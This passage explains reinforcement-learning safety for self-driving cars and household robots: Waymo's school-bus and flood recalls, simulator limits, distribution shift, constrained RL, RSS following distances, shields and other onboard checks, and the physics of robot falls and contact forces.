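Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one, but their checks would still catch gross errors. A developer could have a learned critic score a successful trip, a crash and a parked car, then calculate how often trips could end in a crash before driving scored worse on average than staying parked. Waymo's Critic, which evaluates the company's driving software during training, would be an obvious candidate for this test, but Waymo hasn't published the scores outsiders would need.

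### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

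The features for not blocking priority vehicles were older than the update, so the fault came from combining them with the new predictions. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty for passing the bus is 5 points, and the penalty for staying put is 10 points times the estimated chance of blocking it. At an estimate of 30%, the penalty for staying is 3 and the car waits. If new prediction software raises the estimate to 70%, that penalty rises to 7 and the car passes, although nobody has changed the goals or their weights. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its software weighs the two goals this way.

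The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the problem that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

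Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its software fixes sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

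Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company linked the defect to 12 citations issued between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It added that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can run out from behind the bus, where the car's sensors may not detect the child in time.

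Waymo's fix in effect reversed the car's priorities, putting staying stopped for the bus ahead of getting out of the way. The two goals clearly conflicted, but this isn't evidence that RL caused the conflict. The recall report doesn't mention RL, rewards or how Waymo trained the software involved, and engineers could have produced the same conflict with two hand-written rules.

The incidents continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

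Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the reply and notes that NHTSA's total count of incidents is confidential. Without that total, it's hard to tell how badly the fix fell short. The period after the fix is also much longer than the two months before it, so most of the incidents could have come after it even if the rate had dropped. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement too, because a citation requires someone to catch the car, and schools close for the summer.

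The later incidents may have had a different cause. Ranking the goals correctly doesn't help if the car doesn't recognise that the bus's lights are flashing, and at least one Austin case involved an error by remote assistance. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding.

### Side effects in the home

A reward can also cause damage by leaving something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the quickest route may be straight through it, and the robot's reward is the same whether or not the vase survives. Such damage is called a negative side effect.

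Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but a home contains thousands of things that a robot shouldn't break, spill or let out of the front door. Amodei and colleagues discuss a general penalty for changing the surroundings:

$$R'(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, d(s, s_{\text{idle}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the chore, $s_{\text{idle}}$ is the state the home would be in if the robot had done nothing, $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. The penalty would protect the vase, but choosing $d$ is difficult because a tidy bedroom differs from an untidy one in hundreds of small ways, while an open gas tap differs from a closed one by only a few degrees of rotation. With a large $\lambda$ the robot would do no housework, and with a small one it might still break the vase. Knox and colleagues warn that such penalties can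 also have the same problems as reward shaping.

The robots that now practise housework are scored much more simply, mostly on whether the chore succeeded and sometimes on how long it took. None of the published scores includes a general penalty for side effects. The few specific penalties, such as counting spilled espresso as a failure, cover accidents that researchers expected in their own experiments.

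The indifference calculation applies to these robots too. Physical Intelligence's robots lose one point per time step, or 50 a second, so finishing ten seconds sooner saves 500 points. The company describes the penalty for failure but doesn't give a figure. If it were 10,000 points, for example, the robot could accept up to five extra failures per hundred attempts to save ten seconds on each without lowering its average score. If the success criteria leave out a nearby lamp, the robot could knock it over on every attempt without losing points for it, provided the shirt was folded.

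Demonstrations supply some of the care that the reward leaves out. People who guide a robot through folding laundry don't sweep lamps off the table, and a policy first trained to copy them will tend to avoid it too. But it can learn this only from demonstrations in which something breakable was within reach.

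## Simulators and situations the training did not cover

A policy's training may leave out many things besides breakable objects. Developers use simulators to fill these gaps cheaply, but a policy trained in a simulator also learns the errors in the simulator's model of the world.

### Replayed, reactive and generated traffic

When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other road users behave as real people did, but they react to the driver in the recording rather than to the policy being trained. Suppose a van slowed down to let that driver merge. In the simulator it slows at the same moment whatever the policy does, so the policy can pull out without giving the van's driver time to notice and still earn the reward for a clean merge. After enough such scenes, the policy may rely on gaps that real drivers wouldn't leave.

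In closed-loop simulation, other road users react according to written rules or learned models of human drivers, but their behavior tends to be too regular. If every simulated driver brakes promptly when the policy cuts in, the policy learns that cutting in is safe, even though a real driver looking at a phone may not brake in time. Making some simulated drivers careless helps if developers anticipate the relevant kinds of carelessness.

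Many test scenes begin as recordings that software rebuilds and then varies. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes how this is done. Data from the car, the traffic lights and roadside sensors arrive at different rates, so the software first aligns them in time. Otherwise a light might turn green before the cars waiting for it had arrived. For a scene in which another car cuts in, the software varies the gap, the relative speed and the timing, discards impossible combinations and keeps the riskiest versions. Its risk score combines time to collision, distance to other objects, lane departure, jerky motion and collisions. A stretch of deep water on an empty road would score low on all of these, so the software would probably not select it.

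In a generated world, the most extensive kind of simulation, a network trained on video and other sensor data produces the whole scene, including what the car's cameras would record, and predicts what happens next. Waymo trains its driving software partly in such worlds, using a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that the company says can produce tornadoes and wandering elephants, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. The best argument for generated worlds is that the policy would otherwise get no practice with such rare events.

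These events are also the hardest to check. A generated elephant can look right but turn or charge in ways no real elephant would, and Waymo probably has no recordings to compare it with. The policy might then learn a manoeuvre that works only against the simulated elephant.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate these models is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that when one AI system trains another, the source of the ground truth is unclear. Waymo replied by citing its crash record, but that record reflects the whole system, including its maps, onboard checks and experience on real roads, so it can't show how accurate the generated worlds are.

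Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, gave a more direct answer by comparing how its system drives in matched real and simulated tests. It reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. But a matched test requires a real drive, so the method can't cover tornadoes, and the average can be high even if there are large errors in a few rare scenes. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, agrees with the critics that companies should have to prove a simulator is realistic.

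### The cost of varying the physics

Varying the simulated physics at random has a cost, because a single policy then has to suit many different worlds. Take a car that can see 20 metres of clear road. If we ignore reaction time, the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is:

$$v = \sqrt{2\mu g d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $d$ is the clear distance. On dry asphalt, with $\mu$ at about 0.8, the limit is 64 km/h. On packed snow, with $\mu$ at 0.3, it is 39 km/h. A policy that can't distinguish the two surfaces must either keep to 39 km/h on both or sometimes fail to stop within the clear distance. Developers can recover some of the lost speed by letting the policy use recent measurements, such as wheel slip, but the policy then needs enough training to learn to interpret them.

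Variation also covers only the properties that developers chose to vary. No value of $\mu$ describes a car that has started to float.

Assumptions about the floor or road are easier to find in a hand-written controller than in a learned one. System 0, the balance controller that Figure trained under varied physics, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Engineers could at least read those lines, but they have to find the new controller's limits mostly by testing it.

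### From a simulator to a real van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy from the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin, without training it on any real driving. The policy came from *DriveVLM-RL*, which uses vision-language models to calculate rewards during training.

In CARLA, the policy received a perfect overhead map of the road and everything on it, but on the van it had only a front camera. The team used a ready-made network to label each pixel of the camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, then projected the labels onto an overhead map as if the ground were flat. When tested in CARLA, this method found 79% of the road surface in front of the car, but only 42% of what it marked as road was road. For vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, the overlap with the true map was below 1% because the method placed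 them only roughly. The team then trained the policy in CARLA for another 500,000 steps on these poorer maps to get it used to them.

The van also steers differently from the simulated car. If both turn their front wheels by the same angle, the van follows a wider curve because its axles are further apart. The team had the policy output a desired curvature $\kappa$ and speed instead, and calculated the wheel angle for each vehicle:

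$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

$L$ is the distance between the axles, 2.875 metres for the simulated car and 3.67 metres for the van. A turn with a 10-metre radius ($\kappa = 0.1$) needs a wheel angle of about 16° in the simulated car and 20° in the van. Measuring and calibrating the van took about half an hour.

On 23 December 2025, the policy completed 18 of 20 trials following another car, 16 of 20 passing a fixed obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. A policy trained with a simpler reward and transferred in the same way completed 14, 5 and 2 of the 20 trials in each task. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in four trials with the first policy and 16 with the second. The better reward probably explains much of the difference, but only one policy was transferred for each reward, so luck in training may have contributed.

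A separate safety layer kept the van below 15 km/h, although the policy could request up to 35 km/h. When the team replayed camera footage from the test sites with the van stationary, the policy requested about 32 to 34 km/h on clear road, and still 30 km/h on average when the detector found a hazard near the stop sign. A van at 30 km/h needs four times the braking distance of one at 15 km/h and hits with four times the energy. Replayed footage can't respond to braking, so the policy might have slowed more in a real approach. The trials show only that the policy worked fairly well with the speed cap and an attentive safety driver, and don't show that it would be safe at the speeds it requested. Huang and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that higher speeds would need tighter calibration and perhaps more cameras.

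The results were much worse in simulation than in the real trials because the real trials were short, slow and simple. On simulated routes with dense traffic and traffic lights, the original policy succeeded 57% of the time. The success rate fell to 37% with the new controls and to 27% when the camera-based maps were added as well. In 30 drives, the version with both changes succeeded eight times, collided nine times and ran a red light 13 times.

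Distribution shift was clearest when the team tested the policy in new towns. They had trained it in one CARLA town. In four others, both the original and the transferred policy succeeded on at most 10% of routes, even though the original policy had the perfect map.

Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about how much performance the transfer can cost. The part that covers differences between simulated and real camera maps is:

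$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{sim}} - \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta_{\text{obs}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are the expected total rewards with simulated and real maps, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The gap $\delta_{\text{obs}}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the frequency of each kind of map differs between the two sets. The team used $\gamma = 0.98$, so the possible loss is $5000\,R_{\max}\,\delta_{\text{obs}}$. The best and worst possible totals are only $100\,R_{\max}$ apart, so the guarantee rules nothing out once $\delta_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds 0.02. Maps from a simulator and from a street in Wisconsin almost certainly differ by more than that.

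### Floods and traffic police

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in early May, describes a defect where the car may slow but not stop when it detects potentially impassable water on faster roads. Driving into the water can cause a loss of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

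Waymo's first remedy, which took effect the same day, used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that might flood. It doesn't change what a car does when it reaches deep water, so it wouldn't help if a water main burst on a dry day. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that a permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

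The filing leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank. Distribution shift is a plausible explanation, because slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle and a policy trained on few floods might well respond to a flood the same way. But a hand-written rule could produce the same behaviour.

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars again, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, links the problem at junctions to a similar incident on a California freeway. Highway patrol officers sometimes slow traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on, so that crews can clear debris or an accident further ahead. A Waymo car caught behind one of these rolling road blocks tried to drive past it, and the officers had to hold it back. If it had got through, it could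 have reached people working on a road they believed was closed. Waymo's remedy is a software update.

Waymo had anticipated this kind of scene and already used a vision-language model to interpret officers' hand signals. These scenes are difficult because an officer can contradict nearly everything else at the junction, including the lights. In most training examples a car should stop at red and go at green, but an officer may require the opposite. A car will ignore the officer if it gives hand signals too little weight, but with too much weight it may run a red light because a passer-by waved. Hogan adds that a car may also lose sight of the officer, or follow directions onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

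### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Every new customer's home differs from a household robot's training environments. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. In a separate test, they moved unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer with 94% success. The rate fell to 74% when the training data left out pictures and text from the web, and to 31% when it left out data from stationary robots in many other homes.

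The number of homes in the training data also affected how well the model did. With data from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model that had also trained in the test homes. That is encouraging, because a company can afford to collect data in 100 homes. Physical Intelligence says the model still often makes mistakes in choosing what to do next and in its movements.

Figure ran a larger and stricter test in 2026. On 17 September its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoids were working "without any new training". Figure had not trained the robots on these homes or objects, but it had fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores on data from other places, as the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

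The new model, Helix 2.5, first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. For comparison, Figure trained a second model with the same design and the same data for each chore, but without Index. A Korean developers' forum copied the counts from Figure's chart, in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026):

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
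| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports an overall rate of 9% without Index, although the counts give 8.3%. The difference between the rates with and without Index is large either way, and because only Index changed, it is good evidence that the human recordings helped the robots work in new homes.

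These success rates look low next to Physical Intelligence's partly because Figure gave no credit for partial success. Physical Intelligence averaged over the steps of a task, so a robot that put away nine of ten objects would score 90%. Figure counted a trial as a failure if even one toy was left on the floor. If the robot put away each toy independently with probability $p$, it would clear all 14 with probability $p^{14}$, and a 40% success rate would imply a $p$ of about 94%. The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel. An owner would probably accept one stray toy, but would have to check the room after every session.

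The 183 failures included any trial in which the robot left the chore unfinished, exceeded the time limit (for example, one minute per toy or three per towel) or needed a person to step in for safety. An unfolded towel is harmless, but a safety intervention means that someone watching thought the robot was about to do harm. Neither PyTorchKR nor 腾讯科技 reports how many safety interventions there were, so there could have been none or dozens. The chores involved toys and bedding, which are much safer to drop than knives or hot pans.

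Competitors were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports his criticism in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) and adds that a home robot may work around fragile objects, children and pets. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, called the results proof that imitation learning can't generalise. That is too strong, because some learned behaviour clearly transferred to the new homes. Zhao's criticism is harder to answer. Salvador reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

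Figure expects more data to help. It trained models on Index datasets of four sizes, each twice as large as the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. Figure used the results from the three smaller datasets to predict the error with the largest one very accurately. But a robot with a small prediction error can still fail to finish a chore, because mistakes can compound over several minutes. The success rates compare only training with and without Index, so they don't show how much more data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

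### Recognising the unfamiliar

A machine that recognised an unfamiliar situation could slow down, stop or call a person. Physical Intelligence says its robots could in future ask for help in such situations. But the ability to recognise them is usually learned too, and can fail for the same reasons as the policy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies the road ahead as dry, wet or covered by a puddle. It gives each category $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

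$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's probabilities for its categories always add up to 1, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If a flood produces scores of 5 for puddle, 2 for wet and 1 for dry, the network classifies it as a puddle with 94% confidence. Adding a fourth category for floods would help with floods, but the network would still have to classify a sinkhole as one of the four.

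To detect unfamiliar scenes, developers can train several networks and check whether they disagree, or measure how far a scene lies from the training examples. But networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. The measured distance depends on which features the network has learned to compare, so muddy water may be rated as similar to brown asphalt.

Detectors of rare events also raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 in every million scenes are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary scenes. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A car that stopped for every alarm would block traffic and risk rear-end collisions. Its developers would probably make the detector less sensitive, and it would then miss more of the unfamiliar scenes.

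The Madison van experiment included a detector that flagged hazards for closer analysis but didn't affect the driving. It flagged no frames while the van followed another car, 19% of frames in the obstacle footage, and 46% in the stop-sign footage. These figures can't show how many hazards it missed, because an object detector of the same family also determined which frames counted as hazardous. Such a detector finds the kinds of object it was trained on, so it is useful for detecting pedestrians but not hazards absent from its training data.

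A system also has to respond safely to what it detects. Waymo's car detected that the flood might be impassable but drove on. Stopping would have been better there, but it isn't always safe. A home robot that stops while carrying a pan of boiling water still has to put the pan down somewhere.

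## Onboard checks and physical limits

A policy will sometimes encounter situations it can't recognise, so developers also limit what it can do. They can apply limits during training, use software to check each action before the machine carries it out, or make the machine's body too weak or too soft to do much harm.

### A limit on average risk

In ordinary RL, designers include a penalty for crashing in the reward and have to guess how large it should be. Constrained RL takes crashes out of the reward and gives them a limit of their own:

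$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total of a separate cost, such as 1 for each crash, and $d$ is the limit on that total. Designers still have to choose $d$, but it is much easier to interpret than a penalty in points. They could set it to one crash per 829,000 km, the American average for police-reported crashes.

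Training algorithms commonly solve this problem with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier works like a crash penalty that the algorithm adjusts by itself. If the simulated car crashes in 3% of trips and the limit is 1%, $\lambda$ rises and the policy becomes more careful. If the crash rate falls below 1%, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can again take risks that earn more reward. When speed and safety conflict, training therefore tends to settle near the limit instead of well below it.

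The limit applies to the average over all trips, so a car can meet it and still be seriously dangerous on some of them. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10,000 trips and 1% of trips take place in fog. A car that never crashes in clear weather but crashes on one foggy trip in 100 meets the limit exactly, even though the risk on a foggy trip is 100 times the limit.

Developers could set a separate limit for fog, but they would have to do the same for every other dangerous condition, including ones they haven't thought of. The limit also holds only for the situations used in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies trained this way can still break their limits, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

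### A safe following distance

An onboard check judges one action at a time, so it needs a definition of danger that it can apply many times a second. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a well-known set of definitions in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car meanwhile accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is:

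$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at up to $a$, then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car can brake at up to $B$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the smallest gap is zero.

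Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$ m/s², $b = 4$ m/s² and $B = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers about 15 metres before it starts braking and another 124 while braking. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the gap must be at least 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds at that speed.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 21 metres would be enough. But if the engineers assumed 8 m/s² and worn tyres allowed only 4, the rear car would hit the front one at a relative speed of about 49 km/h.

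The cautious assumption causes problems in heavy traffic, where other drivers will move into an 83-metre gap and the car has to drop back each time. When someone cuts in too closely, RSS doesn't treat the car as at fault as long as the car responds properly. The name refers to responsibility because a car can follow every rule and still be in a crash that another driver caused.

### Vetoes, barriers and reachable sets

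A shield is an onboard check that blocks any action that breaks a safety rule. In the simplest version, the policy ranks its possible actions, and the shield goes down the list until one passes.

Yan and colleagues use a shield based on a following distance similar to the one in RSS. If the car ahead is too close, the shield blocks speeding up and holding speed, but allows slowing down, or changing lanes if there is room. If another car is too close behind, the shield also blocks slowing down. If the next lane is full as well, the shield lists holding speed as the only safe action. Holding speed isn't really safe with a car too close ahead, but the shield has to allow some action.

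A shield of this kind does nothing until the car is about to break the rule, so it may then have to intervene abruptly. A control barrier function makes the correction more gradual. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, such as the actual gap minus $d_{\min}$. The check then requires:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the car can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. If the gap is 20 metres above the minimum, it must still be at least 18 metres above it after the next step and 16.2 metres after the one after that. The margin never reaches zero. If the policy's action would break this condition, the check replaces it with the closest action that meets it.

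This works only if some available action always satisfies the condition, and a driver who cuts in can make $h$ negative immediately. Barrier functions can also be too restrictive. Guan and Li point out that the function's form and thresholds determine which states it allows, so it often rules out safe driving.

Reachability analysis works out which states make a crash unavoidable. The software first marks every state in which the car is colliding. It then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If there is a wall 20 metres ahead and no room to swerve, the state is marked even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The car can always avoid a crash from an unmarked state, provided the model of its surroundings is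 right.

There are usually too many states to check one by one. Yan and colleagues describe their car and its four nearest neighbours with 25 numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels would give 10²⁵ combinations. Researchers therefore simplify the traffic or, as Guan and Li do, estimate the marked states with a neural network. But a network can introduce learned mistakes into the check itself.

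### A comparison on a simulated highway

Yan and colleagues compared several of these methods in the CARLA simulator. Their own method improves how a shield treats lanes, for example by counting a car straddling the line as being in both. It also uses up to 11 networks, each choosing from a different set of actions. When the shield rejects an action, a network trained without that action makes the next choice.

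The table shows how often each method drove without a collision. In the "forced cut-ins" test, neighbouring cars sometimes swerved into the self-driving car's lane at close range. The last column shows how often the self-driving car took its exit.

| Method | Two lanes | Two lanes, forced cut-ins | Approaching an exit | Took the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without a check | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0% |
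| Constrained RL with a multiplier | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 89.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Shield | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Shield with better treatment of lanes | 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Yan and colleagues' full method | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

The plain shield prevented every collision in ordinary two-lane traffic. It failed in 62% of drives with forced cut-ins, because its rule protects the car from hard braking ahead but not from a neighbouring car that suddenly swerves. With the full method, the car still collided in 7.1% of these drives, and in 13.4% on a road with more lanes.

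The safety checks also reduced the car's progress somewhat. With the plain shield, the car almost never crashed near the exit, but it missed the exit more than half the time. On the wider road, the full method averaged 7.34 m/s (26 km/h) in ordinary traffic, about 27% below its speed cap. It slowed by another 9% when neighbouring vehicles cut in. The surrounding traffic, which started at only 18 to 22 km/h, probably caused much of the gap to the cap. RL without a check drove fast, but it crashed most often as traffic became denser.

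The shield also helped during training. On the two-lane road, the shielded policies had no or almost no collisions while training, whereas the policy without a check collided in almost every training drive. This benefit matters most for robots that train in the real world.

These results support using shields, but they don't show that the method would be safe on a highway. The speed cap was 36 km/h, and the simulator gave the car the exact positions of nearby vehicles. At the car's average speed, a test of 1,000 drives lasting at most 40 seconds each covers about 290 km, far less than 829,000 km per crash. The unchecked policy is also a weak baseline, with only 500,000 training steps, or about 17 hours of driving. It avoided collisions in 97.3% of motorway merges but only 8.6% of two-lane drives. A better-trained policy would probably have needed the shield less.

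### Switching to a backup driver

A check can also switch the system to a simpler controller when the policy becomes unreliable, for example because of delay. If the computer takes an extra 0.2 seconds to process a scene, a car at 30 m/s moves another six metres in that time, so the policy's action is based on outdated information.

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied a switch from a learned policy to rule-based controllers on a simulated highway. The switch starts a timer at each step. If the policy's view of the road hasn't arrived within a set time, such as 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, one of two rule-based controllers takes over. They used a mathematical model of the switch to find a good combination of time limits and controllers.

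With an average delay of 0.3 seconds, the switch increased the median headway (the time gap to the car in front) from 4.3 to 7.8 seconds, but it also raised the probability of leaving the lane from 28% to 36%. With an average delay of 0.1 seconds, it added only 0.4 seconds of headway and raised the probability of leaving the lane from 0.6% to 4.1%. For short delays, the switch probably did more harm than good. Backup controllers and the process of switching to them need as much testing as the policy they replace.

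### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo calls the onboard check in its cars a validation layer. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed path breaks its physical or legal limits or risks a collision. Waymo says it won't expand driverless service without this layer.

Waymo's onboard checking layer uses both RL and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Engineers can write a stopping distance as a formula, but traffic law often requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a stationary bus is parked or letting children off. A learned check can handle more of these cases, but it can also misjudge them. Yan and colleagues warn that language models used to set limits during training may hallucinate those limits, particularly in rare events. The same could happen in an onboard check, though Waymo hasn't disclosed what its generative component does.

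It also hasn't published how often the layer rejects a path, how often it is wrong, or what the car does after a rejection. It calls the layer independent, but doesn't say whether the layer has its own perception or relies on the driving software's. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the driving software proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions, and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in ten million decisions. But if half of the dangerous paths result from a perception error that the layer shares, it misses all of those, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 200,000 decisions, which is about half as often as with no layer at all.

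No check of proposed paths can protect a pedestrian whom the sensors missed, because the path through her looks clear. Collision checks also allow illegal driving that poses no risk of a collision, such as slowly passing a stopped school bus on an empty street. A check for traffic violations could stop the car there.

A check that only accepts or rejects proposed paths can't supply a good one. If the car should pull over for an ambulance but every proposed path continues along the lane, all of the paths may be wrong even if they avoid collisions.

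### When switching off causes a fall

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to a workbench usually makes it safe, because brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so it falls if it loses power. Figure's balance controller, for example, sends new motor commands 1,000 times a second.

The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass $m$ and the height $h$ of its centre of mass:

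$$E = mgh$$

If a 1.7-metre robot falls like a stiff, uniform pole, its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres. The fall releases about 250 joules if the robot weighs 30 kg, roughly the weight of 1X's NEO, and about 584 joules if it weighs 70 kg. A 7 kg bowling ball would have to drop from 3.6 metres to match the energy of the lighter robot's fall and from 8.5 metres to match the heavier one's.

The speed of the fall doesn't depend on weight. The top of a pole of length $L$ reaches the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$, which is about 7 m/s (25 km/h) here. A real robot may fold at the knees and land more gently, and only part of its energy would go into someone underneath. Still, making the robot lighter is one of the few measures that help in every fall.

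A robot can kneel or sit down before cutting its power. This takes time, a charged battery and a working balance controller, but a fault in the battery or controller may be the reason for stopping. The right response to the emergency button also depends on the situation. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, its motors should stop immediately, but if a child is standing beside it, cutting the power could make it fall on her.

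Designers can ease the problem by making unpowered joints resist movement so the robot sinks slowly, though it may still topple sideways. A robot with a wide, heavy, wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stands without power, but it can't climb stairs.

### Limiting the force of contact

A home robot can't do its work without touching things, so a check that prevents all contact would be useless. Designers instead try to keep contact gentle. If a moving arm hits a part of the body that can't move away, the peak force is roughly:

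$$F = v\sqrt{km}$$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed, $m$ is the mass that effectively takes part in the impact, and $k$ is the combined stiffness of the robot's surface and the body part. The formula comes from treating the contact as a spring that absorbs all the arm's energy.

An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, both invented for illustration, would hit with about 632 newtons at 1 m/s. To stay within a limit of 150 newtons, it could move no faster than about 0.24 m/s. Padding that cut the stiffness to a tenth would reduce the force at 1 m/s to 200 newtons and raise the permitted speed to 0.75 m/s.

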